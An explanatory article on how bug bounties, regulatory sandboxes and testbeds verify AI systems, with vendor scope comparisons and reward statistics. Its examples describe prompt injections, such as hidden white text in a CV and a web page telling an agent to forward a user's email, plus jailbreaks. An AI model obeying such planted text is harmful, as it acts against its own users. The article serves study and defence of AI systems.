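# Bug bounties, regulatory sandboxes and public testbeds for verifying AI systems

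## What the three tools are and what they can verify

Bug bounties, regulatory sandboxes and public testbeds are ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system with the help of people who did not build it. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. A public testbed is a shared set of facilities, scenarios and measures that different parties can use to test AI systems in the same way. The three were first used in software security, financial regulation and engineering, respectively.

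The three tools respond to a problem of access. A developer may say that its system is safe, fair or legally compliant, but the model, the training data and most of the test results stay inside the company, so customers and the people the system affects largely have to take the claim on trust. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares this with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft manufacturer comes from the laws, norms and institutions around it and owes little to its safety publicity. More than 80 organisations had published AI principles by then, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them.

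Brundage and colleagues proposed verifiable claims as a remedy. A verifiable claim is a statement precise enough for evidence and argument to help show whether it is true or false. A promise to follow a written protocol for user data qualifies, but a promise to act in society's interest is hardly precise enough. Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system with evidence that someone other than its developer can produce or inspect. It is looser than formal verification in computer science, which seeks a mathematical proof, and it usually provides a degree of confidence.

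Developers acting in good faith need outsiders too. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report faults in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly once customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. Outside experts and users outnumber developers, and they bring knowledge of those settings, new methods of attack and independence.

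### Flaws and attacks

A flaw is a condition or behaviour that lets a system break a stated or implied safety, security or fairness policy. Longpre and colleagues deliberately use the word broadly, to include flaws that involve no malice and have not yet hurt anyone. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Security professionals use "vulnerability" for a condition that may lead to an incident.

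In an invented hiring system, a language model reads CVs and ranks applicants for an employer. If the model marks down applicants who have taken maternity leave, that is a flaw, even though no attacker is involved. Other flaws appear only under attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. For example, a recruiter might use clever wording to get the model to guess which applicants are pregnant. Prompt injection is text that a third party plants to make an AI agent act against its user. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a CV to rank that CV first, and the employer would be the victim.

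Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to judge the results. Exercises differed in the attacker they assumed, what they tested and what people did with the findings. The same study warned that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red teaming with other tests, since it is only one part of testing and validating a system.

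Red teaming is a method that any of the three tools can use. A bounty pays for it, a testbed can host it, and a sandbox plan can include it. The tools are arrangements between people, and they differ in who is in charge and who holds the results.

| | Bug bounty | Regulatory sandbox | Public testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Usually the developer, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd | A regulator | A public body, research institute or group of organisations |
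| Who tests | Outside researchers and users | The firm, under supervision, sometimes with technical experts | Developers, researchers or recruited testers |
| What they test | The systems and kinds of flaw that the developer agrees to pay for | One firm's product, sometimes on real customers | Several systems, on the same scenarios and measures |
| When | Mostly after deployment, sometimes on a trial release | Before full launch | Before or after deployment |
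| What comes out | Reports of single flaws, which may stay private | Guidance to the firm and a written account of the test | Scores or findings that allow comparison |

### Where the tools come from

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding software faults, began as something close to a publicity device. In 1983 the company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. A better-known precedent is the "Bugs Bounty" that Netscape announced in October 1995 for trial versions of its Navigator 2.0 web browser. *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mocking post to the cypherpunks mailing list, reproduces the rules. Netscape offered $1,000 for a security bug if it was severe, nobody had found it before and Netscape could reproduce it. Lesser security bugs earned an item from the company's shop, and the finders of other severe bugs entered a draw for 50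 mugs and 50 polo shirts. Netscape alone decided what was severe, and the post's author doubted that its marketing department could recognise a security bug. The Mozilla Foundation's programme, announced in *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004), offered $500 for each critical security bug, and the foundation's staff likewise judged which bugs qualified.

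Netscape's conditions made a paid report good evidence that a bug existed, because the company had seen the bug occur on its own machines. But the conditions gave nobody a reason to find out how common such bugs were, because a second report of the same bug earned nothing.

Proposals to extend bounties to AI came late in the next decade. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether AI vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits, and whether governments or charities might pay where vendors would not, for example for open-source machine-learning software. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety. They argued that people outside a company had too little incentive to find and report such problems, and no formal process for doing so. Journalists and civil society groups had done much of this work,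 and some problems took serious analysis to find, such as the racial bias that researchers uncovered in a health-care algorithm affecting millions of patients.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that bounties cannot ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair, because some properties are hard to discover even for a reward and the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. They also noted that the analogy with software bugs is imperfect. A company might sensibly pay to learn about an AI flaw it has no way to fix, because it could then warn users accurately.

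The regulatory sandbox was instead inspired by the clinical trial. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea to Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser. The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, to study whether it would work. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) described a "safe space" where firms could test new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. One option was a waiver, a regulator's agreement not to apply a named rule to a participant for a fixed time. The paper's example was an early form of automated judgement. A firm would offer computer-generated financial advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through.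 The firm would learn how its algorithm compared with human assessment, and customers would have some protection if the algorithm did worse.

The scheme opened for applications in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two rounds; the regulator accepted 50, and 41 of them tested. Regulators elsewhere quickly copied the scheme. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of jurisdictions with such schemes at more than 70 by the early 2020s. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI.

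In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. This meaning is unrelated to the regulatory one, but the two are easy to confuse because AI projects may need both kinds of sandbox. Even the FCA proposed a "virtual sandbox" alongside its supervised scheme, where firms could try products on shared data without entering the real market. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish the two by who takes part. A technical sandbox supplies tools and computing for experiments, and no authority needs to be present. In a regulatory sandbox, a competent authority supervises the work and explains what the law requires, with or without the help of technical facilities.

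Testbeds descend from shared engineering facilities. In the early 1870s William Froude built a long water tank at Torquay for the British Admiralty and towed scale models of ships through it to measure their resistance. He could compare the results because he tested different hulls in the same water at controlled speeds. This did not show that a model a few feet long could predict the behaviour of a warship, so Froude had HMS Greyhound towed at sea to find out. He was checking the external validity of his tank tests, which is how far their results held outside the tank.

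AI testbeds also use a common procedure, and it is also uncertain whether their results carry over to the world outside the test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, to which four owners submitted models or applications. The organisers drew the attackers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier pilot by the US standards institute NIST, and had them use one testing interface to look for failures in six categories of risk. On whether results carry over, *Reality Check* (2025) contrasts benchmarking, which examines a model or system, with field testing, which observes people using AI over several sessions under partly controlled conditions. A model that ranks a fixed set of CVs well may still do harm if recruiters stop reading the CVs it places low, and only a test that includes recruiters would show this.

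### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Much disagreement about these tools comes from confusing three statements: "this flaw exists", "flaws of this kind are rare" and "this system meets the rule". The invented hiring system shows how much these statements differ.

A bug bounty is well suited to producing reproducible evidence of a specific flaw. Suppose an outside researcher gives a hiring system two CVs that are identical except that one mentions a year of maternity leave, and the system ranks one applicant 12th and the other 90th. The researcher repeats the test several times, in case the model's answers vary by chance, and the gap remains. Anyone with access to the same version can confirm the flaw. The researcher does not need to see the training data or know why the flaw occurs, and the developer's general assurances of fairness do not refute the result.

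The pair of CVs doesn't show how often the flaw occurs. The researcher searched for a flaw and stopped after finding one, so the result can't be used to calculate a rate. If 40 researchers send in 40 valid reports, the developer learns of at most 40 flaws, but not how often each occurs. Receiving no reports is also inconclusive, because the system may be sound or the reward may have been too small to attract researchers.

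To show that such flaws are rare, someone has to draw a sample of CVs that resembles the real applicants, decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and count the failures. If 30 of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs show the gap, the true rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. If none does, the rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 pairs. For an employer with 200,000 applicants a year, 0.3 per cent is 600 people. The calculation also assumes that next year's applicants resemble the sample, and it does not hold for prompt injection, because applicants who learn of a working trick will copy it. A testbed can supply the sample and count the failures, but its scenarios have to match the use in question.

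The claim "This system meets the rule" depends on matters that no number of test CVs can settle. Ahern notes that the AI Act treats software for filtering job applicants as high-risk. Its provider must therefore complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold or used. Those requirements include a risk management system, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, most of which an outsider with a login cannot see. A proven flaw is also not automatically a breach. The single pair of CVs would show a breach of a rule against any unequal treatment, but it might not show a breach of a duty to take appropriate measures against bias. Somebody with legal authority has to say which kind of rule applies.

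A regulatory sandbox directly involves a regulatory authority, which neither a bug bounty nor a public testbed does by itself. The authority writes an exit report on what was done and learned, and Buscemi and colleagues expect firms to use it as supporting evidence in later audits. But the authority's role in the sandbox is to guide the firm, and Ahern stresses that the firm leaves without any legal presumption that its system conforms.

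Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to support large claims with partial evidence of this kind. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing these engineers' method, which breaks a large claim into smaller ones and requires an explicit argument linking each to its evidence. They expect that a claim that a complex system complies with the relevant laws will need many kinds of evidence. In the hiring case, the bounty reports, the thousand pairs of CVs and the exit report would each support a different part of the claim. The arguments linking this evidence to the claim would also need checking, starting with whether the testers examined the same version that the employer bought.

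## Which AI flaws companies pay for, and who may test

A bug bounty can find only the flaws that its rules allow people to look for, so even a common flaw may never appear in its results. These rules, called the bounty's scope, set which products researchers may test, which flaws earn money, what proof a report needs, which actions testers must avoid, who may take part and what legal protection they receive.

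### How the rules limit the search

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a narrow public bounty for security flaws. Under the policy of 7 May 2026, it pays for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It does not pay for jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and asks people to email these to a separate address. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme and directed all reports to the bounty. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a set of published rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment.

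A report to Anthropic must include steps that reproduce the flaw and a working proof of concept showing that the attack succeeds. The company may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities that share a cause.

Testers may not attack other people's accounts, trick Anthropic's staff, disrupt the service or keep data they come across, and they must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw. These rules protect customers but limit the evidence testers can gather. A researcher testing a prompt injection has to plant the text from one account and act as the victim in another. This can prove that the attack works, but not how many real users would open the document containing the text or approve the agent's next step.

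The list of eligible products can be just as restrictive. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its AI assistant, which researchers must test from a personal account. For the workplace version, Microsoft ran a separate bounty from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event could earn rewards. Google also holds invitation-only events. Its first one devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

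Some companies narrowed access during 2026 because AI-written reports had flooded their programmes. In July, the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google froze product vulnerability submissions to its bounty for open-source software (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*).

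Safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test within stated rules. Researchers need it because getting round a security control may otherwise break computer-misuse law or the terms of service. Anthropic promises to take no legal action against people who, in its sole judgment, make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The promise does not mention account bans. It is also unclear whether the promise protects people who test jailbreaks, because it covers research on vulnerabilities and the programme excludes jailbreaks. An earlier version of OpenAI's security bounty rules refused payment for jailbreaks but explicitly extended safe harbour to people who studied them within the policy.

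### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, carried out the first systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI flaws. They selected 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms. They searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site for its disclosure policy.

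They found no public reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36 per cent). Another 40 per cent ran a paid bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 8 per cent gave only a contact address or similar channel. Only 48 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks in their rules. Model providers did so most often, at 48 per cent.

A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI, yet the company had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. But researchers could not have known in advance that it would accept such a report, and they often lacked legal protection too. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that did not. Across both groups, that is roughly 54 vendors, or one in five of the whole sample.

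Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
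| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages rest on very few policies. Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, and 3 of them accepted them; the other 253 vendors took no position. If one of the eight refusals became an acceptance, the rate would rise from 27 to 36 per cent. The same change would double the rate for hallucination, from 14 to 29 per cent. The count also gives a travel website the same weight as Google. The broad order is more reliable than the exact rates. Vendors readily accept flaws that expose data or the model itself, and mostly refuse those that concern what the model writes.

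Eight vendors justified exclusions by saying the flaws had no demonstrable impact, and seven by saying the supposed attack was expected behaviour. Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five vendors said the results did not reproduce reliably. Four considered the risk low, including GitHub, which accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability. Only two said they could not patch the flaw, although this argument is prominent in the debate over jailbreaks.

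Piao and colleagues compared the policies with harms reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They linked 320 incidents up to December 2024 to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 per cent of these incidents and misinformation for 15 per cent, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such content problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much more attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model err), which together made up less than 10 per cent of incidents.

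The mismatch is real but hard to measure. Piao and colleagues write that most public incidents concern content, but the two groups add up to 41 per cent, which is the largest share but not a majority. The true share could be lower, because the database relies on news reports and public submissions. Journalists may readily cover a chatbot that insults a customer but never hear about a data leak that a company quietly fixes. Even so, reporting bias cannot easily explain the gap between 41 per cent of incidents and 5 per cent of vendors.

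### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened a public programme on 25 March 2026 for risks that its security bounty did not cover. OpenAI (2026) pays for flaws in three areas:

- **AI agents.** An attacker's text takes control of a user's agent, or an agent does something else that is plausibly and materially harmful. This includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.
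- **Proprietary information.** A model reveals confidential details related to its reasoning, or a vulnerability exposes other company secrets.
- **Accounts and the platform.** Someone evades a ban, defeats a control against automated use or manipulates the signals that mark an account as trustworthy.

Only the first of these areas is mainly about harm to users. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme, along with general bypasses of its content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. Its examples are a model using rude language and a model returning information anybody could find with a search engine. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

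This last condition also affects the size of the reward. The programme pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and the top reports must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to reduce it. The security bounty pays far more, with a new maximum of $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

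### A prompt injection that works 6 times in 20

An agent hijacking qualifies only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page that tells an AI agent to forward its user's latest email to a stranger. She tests it 20 times on her own accounts, and the agent obeys 6 times. The attack does not qualify because its success rate is only 30 per cent.

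With twenty attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12 to 54 per cent, so the attack could meet the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, 6 or fewer successes would occur in about 6 per cent of such tests.

A researcher can also reach the threshold by chance. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, a batch of 20 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of producing 10 or more successes. Someone who ran 14 batches and reported only the best would have about an even chance of reaching the threshold. OpenAI's announcement gives no minimum number of attempts. The rule would be harder to game if OpenAI fixed the number in advance and required researchers to report every attempt.

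A 30 per cent success rate is serious for users. If 1,000 agents read the page, about 300 would forward an email. An attacker can also target the same person repeatedly. With a success rate of *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 30 per cent rate, that chance is 83 per cent for five attempts. It is 51 per cent for two, so the researcher might meet the threshold by presenting two planted messages as one attack. The attempts may not be independent, though, since an agent that resists one message may resist a similar one for the same reason.

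The threshold makes more sense as a way to save engineers' time. To check a fix, an engineer has to repeat the attack enough times that it would probably succeed at least once if the flaw were still there. For an attack that works half the time, five failures in a row are enough, because an unfixed flaw would produce them only 3 per cent of the time. The 30 per cent attack needs nine failures for similar confidence, and an attack that works once in 100 tries needs about 300. Some minimum rate is therefore reasonable, but having to run nine attempts instead of five is a weak reason to turn away an attack that would succeed against nearly a third of the agents exposed to it.

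### How the other programmes compare

Although their wording differs, the large developers generally pay when an attacker uses the AI system to harm another user and refuse when the only result is unwanted text. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, is the main exception among these five because it pays for flaws in other companies' models.

| Programme | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | False or offensive content |
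|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Pays if it hijacks another user's agent at least 50% of the time | Excluded | Needs a demonstrable impact |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Pays if it changes a victim's account or leaks data | Excluded | Excluded; users report it inside the product |
| Microsoft Copilot, as of April 2026 | Pays if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | Excluded if they affect only content or the attacker | Excluded; a separate category on the reporting portal |
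| Anthropic public bounty, May 2026 | Not named; the programme covers infrastructure and code | Excluded; reports go to an email address | Excluded; reports go to the same address |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Pays for harmful material planted in data that a model reads | Pays $500 to $1,000 | No separate category for errors |

Google's AI bug bounty programme pays for prompt injections when a third party plants the text and the victim suffers a loss. It excludes instructions that users type into their own chats, which some people also call prompt injection. This is why press reports on the programme seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, while OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* names two that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a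 summary of someone's email to the attacker.

Microsoft's severity ratings illustrate the distinction for the invented hiring system. Microsoft reserves its Critical and Important ratings for prompt injections that steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf. An applicant who hides white text in a CV to be ranked first does neither. The text only changes the model's output, though the employer may hire the wrong person as a result. If the system marked down applicants who took maternity leave, that would fall under fairness, which Microsoft treats as a content issue. The company can investigate such reports, but it gives them no severity rating and the Copilot bounty does not cover them.

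Companies can also exclude flaws they already know about from a bounty's scope. Microsoft may refuse to pay for whole categories of vulnerability while it looks for a broad fix. Anthropic warns that many reports about bypassing the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, will probably be closed as duplicates because a wider fix is under way. A fall in paid reports during such a period would not show that a product had become safer.

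0DIN takes a different commercial approach. Its *Program Scope* lists 41 named models and products from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It pays $15,000 for a method of extracting a model's learned parameters and up to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, known as a jailbreak. For the Claude models, 0DIN rejects jailbreaks that produce information about illicit drugs, and for several other models it also rejects copyright violations. It may refuse these because they are too easy to find. 0DIN offers $100 for extracting a model's hidden instructions but marks every model on the list as not applicable for that category.

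### The dispute over jailbreaks

Companies argue that a jailbreak affects only the person who performs it. Google (2023) made this distinction by excluding misleading or forbidden content that people produce in their own sessions, while accepting prompt injections that affect decisions about other users. The distinction is sensible for data theft, since people lose something when their agent sends their email to a stranger but not when they trick a chatbot into insulting them.

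The line works less well for other harms. When a model invents medical advice, the victim is the user, and there is no attacker. When a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, the people in danger may never have used the product. The companies address this second risk in private programmes. OpenAI (2026) runs a biology bounty that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most or all of a set of forbidden questions, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes researchers by application. Excluding jailbreaks from the public programmes is therefore a decision about where to handle them and whom to admit, and it cannot be justified entirely by the claim that they are harmless to others.

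The companies also argue that jailbreaks have no self-contained fix. OpenAI wrote in its earlier rules that model safety problems are not individual bugs that it can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. This is a fair description, because retraining a model to refuse one phrasing may leave many others open, whereas a programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test the result.

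Prompt injection weakens this argument, because it exploits the same learned behaviour, yet most vendors with a stated position accept reports of it. Developers can at least limit the damage with controls outside the model, such as making an agent ask before it sends an email. They can also put filters around a model to catch dangerous answers, so some jailbreaks can be fixed. The argument is strongest for isolated errors and rude replies, where neither kind of control offers a clear remedy.

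In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google writes that abuse risks "are often inherent to product features". This sentence is often used to represent the companies' position, and Piao and colleagues, who took the title of their study from it, read it as a reason for excluding content problems. However, Google uses it to introduce a programme that pays for reports of abuse, and argues that it should keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. A flaw without a simple patch can therefore still belong in a bounty programme.

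Critics of the exclusions argue that a report is useful even when no patch exists. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people already hunt for such flaws and post them on social media for fun. Payment would bring more of these findings to developers, who could test future models against them or pause a deployment if the risk were serious enough. Brundage and colleagues had earlier argued for paying on similar grounds, since a company could at least warn its users accurately.

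The critics are right that the exclusions leave out much of the publicly recorded harm. Unpaid channels only partly make up for this. Outsiders can email Anthropic or use Microsoft's portal, but they have less reason to spend a week documenting a problem without pay. OpenAI (2025) also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its entries in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities. A company cannot reasonably cite a security bounty that receives few reports as evidence that its model rarely misleads or insults people.

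Paying for every hallucination would not produce that evidence either, since bounty reports do not show how often a flaw occurs. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring of use, and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not ask vendors to include all content problems in their bounties.

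## How rewards and triage decide what a bounty finds

Within the scope a company sets, a bounty's results depend on who decides to search, where the rewards encourage them to look and how many reports the company's engineers can check. The best measurements come from bounties for ordinary software: Google's online services, the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. These bounties covered faults in code, and only some of their lessons apply to the behaviour of AI models.

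### From report to repair

Triage means sorting reports into valid, duplicate, out of scope and invalid, and ranking the valid ones. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, describes the project's process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A researcher files a report visible only to the researcher and curl's security team, and somebody on the team usually answers within an hour. Several of the seven members then study the claim, run any code that came with it and question the researcher, which takes a few hours to several days. They dismiss most reports, and they move bugs with no security consequences to a public list.

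If the flaw is real, the team works out with the researcher what triggers it and what damage it can do. Together they rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical and write a first patch. While curl still ran a bounty, the rating also determined the payment. According to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), researchers received roughly $500 for a low flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Researchers typically rated their findings several degrees more severe than the team did, and the team sometimes had to overrule them.

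*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure at Google, on a larger scale. Google's security engineers assess the quality of each report and the severity and impact of the flaw, then pass real flaws to the teams responsible for the products. One report can reveal several bugs, although most reveal none. The engineers mark bugs with the same underlying cause as duplicates. A public table lists the maximum reward for each kind of flaw, and reviewers adjust the payment for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how well the researcher wrote the report.

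The number of vulnerabilities a bounty finds depends partly on the reviewers' judgement. In 2026 curl's team raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a flaw that would have led to a public security warning two years earlier may now count as an ordinary bug.

### What Google gained from higher rewards

In July 2024 Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bounty for the first time since 2013. The maximum for Tier 0, which covers systems where a flaw would have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, studied 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They left out later reports partly because AI tools for bug hunting became popular in 2025 and would have made the effect of the higher rewards harder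 to isolate.

They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs per month divided by the percentage change in the average payment per bug:

η = %Δ(bugs per month) / %Δ(average payment)

If payments double, the elasticity is 1 when the number of bugs also doubles and 0.2 when it rises by only a fifth.

| Kind of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity | 95% interval |
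|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 and 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 and 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 and 3.3 | about 125% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The approximate Tier 0 figures are calculated from the proportions and elasticity that Wang and colleagues report. Google's reviewers label exceptional reports "high merit". Severity refers to the attack and tier to the system under attack.

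Higher rewards increased the number of bugs only modestly. Multiplying the monthly count by the average payment gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the change and $202,000 after it. Google paid about $148,000 more each month for 13 more bugs, or roughly $11,500 per additional bug. The per-bug figure overstates the cost of getting more of the same bugs, because the mix also shifted towards more valuable ones.

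The Tier 0 result is much stronger. The whole interval is above 1, so the number of these bugs grew proportionally faster than the payments. The interval is very wide because Google received so few of them, apparently about 6 in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. For high-merit reports the interval includes 1, so the response may have been smaller or larger than the increase in pay. Some of the growth in high-merit reports could reflect better writing, since larger rewards gave researchers more reason to document a bug carefully.

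### What the comparison programmes rule out

Other events in July 2024 might have produced the same pattern. To check this, Wang and colleagues looked at two Google bounties whose posted rewards did not change, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. These had 367 bugs from 199 researchers. The monthly number of bugs rose by 11 per cent, and no category of bug showed a statistically significant change. A general surge of interest in Google's bounties is therefore unlikely to explain the Tier 0 increase.

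The comparison cannot rule out causes specific to the main bounty, such as new code with more serious flaws. The two groups of programmes covered different software and had few researchers in common. The comparison also would not show whether researchers moved to Google from other companies' bounties, although Wang and colleagues knew of no major reward changes at the main competitors during the period.

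The comparison programmes also show a weakness in the elasticities. Their average payment rose by 76 per cent even though Google had not changed their reward tables, evidently because researchers reported a different mix of bugs. Some of the 177 per cent increase in the main bounty may have had the same cause, but the elasticity formula treats all of it as a change in price.

Two further checks support the result for valuable bugs but weaken the one for all bugs. Wang and colleagues first tested for a sudden jump in July 2024. They estimated a jump of 2.3 Tier 0 bugs a month, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.028). For all bugs, they estimated a jump of 10 a month, but the interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. They then excluded bugs in Google Cloud products, because Google had launched a separate Cloud bounty in October 2024. The increase in total bugs disappeared, but the increases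 in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained.

### New hunters and old ones

After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent it their first report each month, but Wang and colleagues found that these newcomers included a small group who were unusually productive. Existing researchers also reported more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. They may already have been able to find such bugs but not considered the search worth their time until the rewards rose.

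Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. In their model, the chance of reaching each further bug is a constant fraction, β, of the chance of reaching the one before. If β is one half, someone who has found one bug will find only one more on average (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), however long they stay. They give this as a reason to keep recruiting, since newcomers have different skills and habits and so try things that earlier researchers did not think of.

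Across the 35 bounties, the number of bugs found grew faster than the number of researchers. But popular software attracts more researchers and may also contain more bugs, so the extra researchers may not explain all of the increase. The model does explain why paying the same people to search for longer brings diminishing returns. Google's experience suggests that a large enough reward can avoid this by drawing experienced researchers to a part of the system they had neglected.

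Maillart and colleagues also found that discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a launch and then fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since the launch. On that curve, a bounty produces about a fifth as many discoveries per week after a year as in its first week. Researchers tended to leave for newly launched bounties, where easy bugs were still available, even though bugs found later in a programme paid more on average. A drop in discoveries at an old bounty may therefore mean only that researchers have left.

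### What duplicates reveal

Bounty programmes generally treat a duplicate as a nuisance and pay nothing for it, but duplicates contain information about the flaws that nobody has reported. Suppose two teams separately test the invented hiring system. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30 per cent. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are also about 30 per cent of the total, which must then be about 100. In general,

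*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *N* is the total number of flaws, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two teams found, and *m* is the number they have in common. The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Bounty hunters break both assumptions when they all look in the same places. Suppose the hiring system has 200 flaws, 40 in its chat window and 160 in the code that reads uploaded files. If each team finds three quarters of the chat flaws and a twentieth of the file flaws, each team finds 38. About 23 of those would be the same flaws, nearly all in the chat window. The formula would then estimate a total of about 63 flaws instead of 200.

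The estimate will instead be far too high if the two teams agree to divide the system between them, because they will find few flaws in common. In a real bounty, some second discoveries never appear in the records because researchers have no reason to report a bug they know someone else has already claimed.

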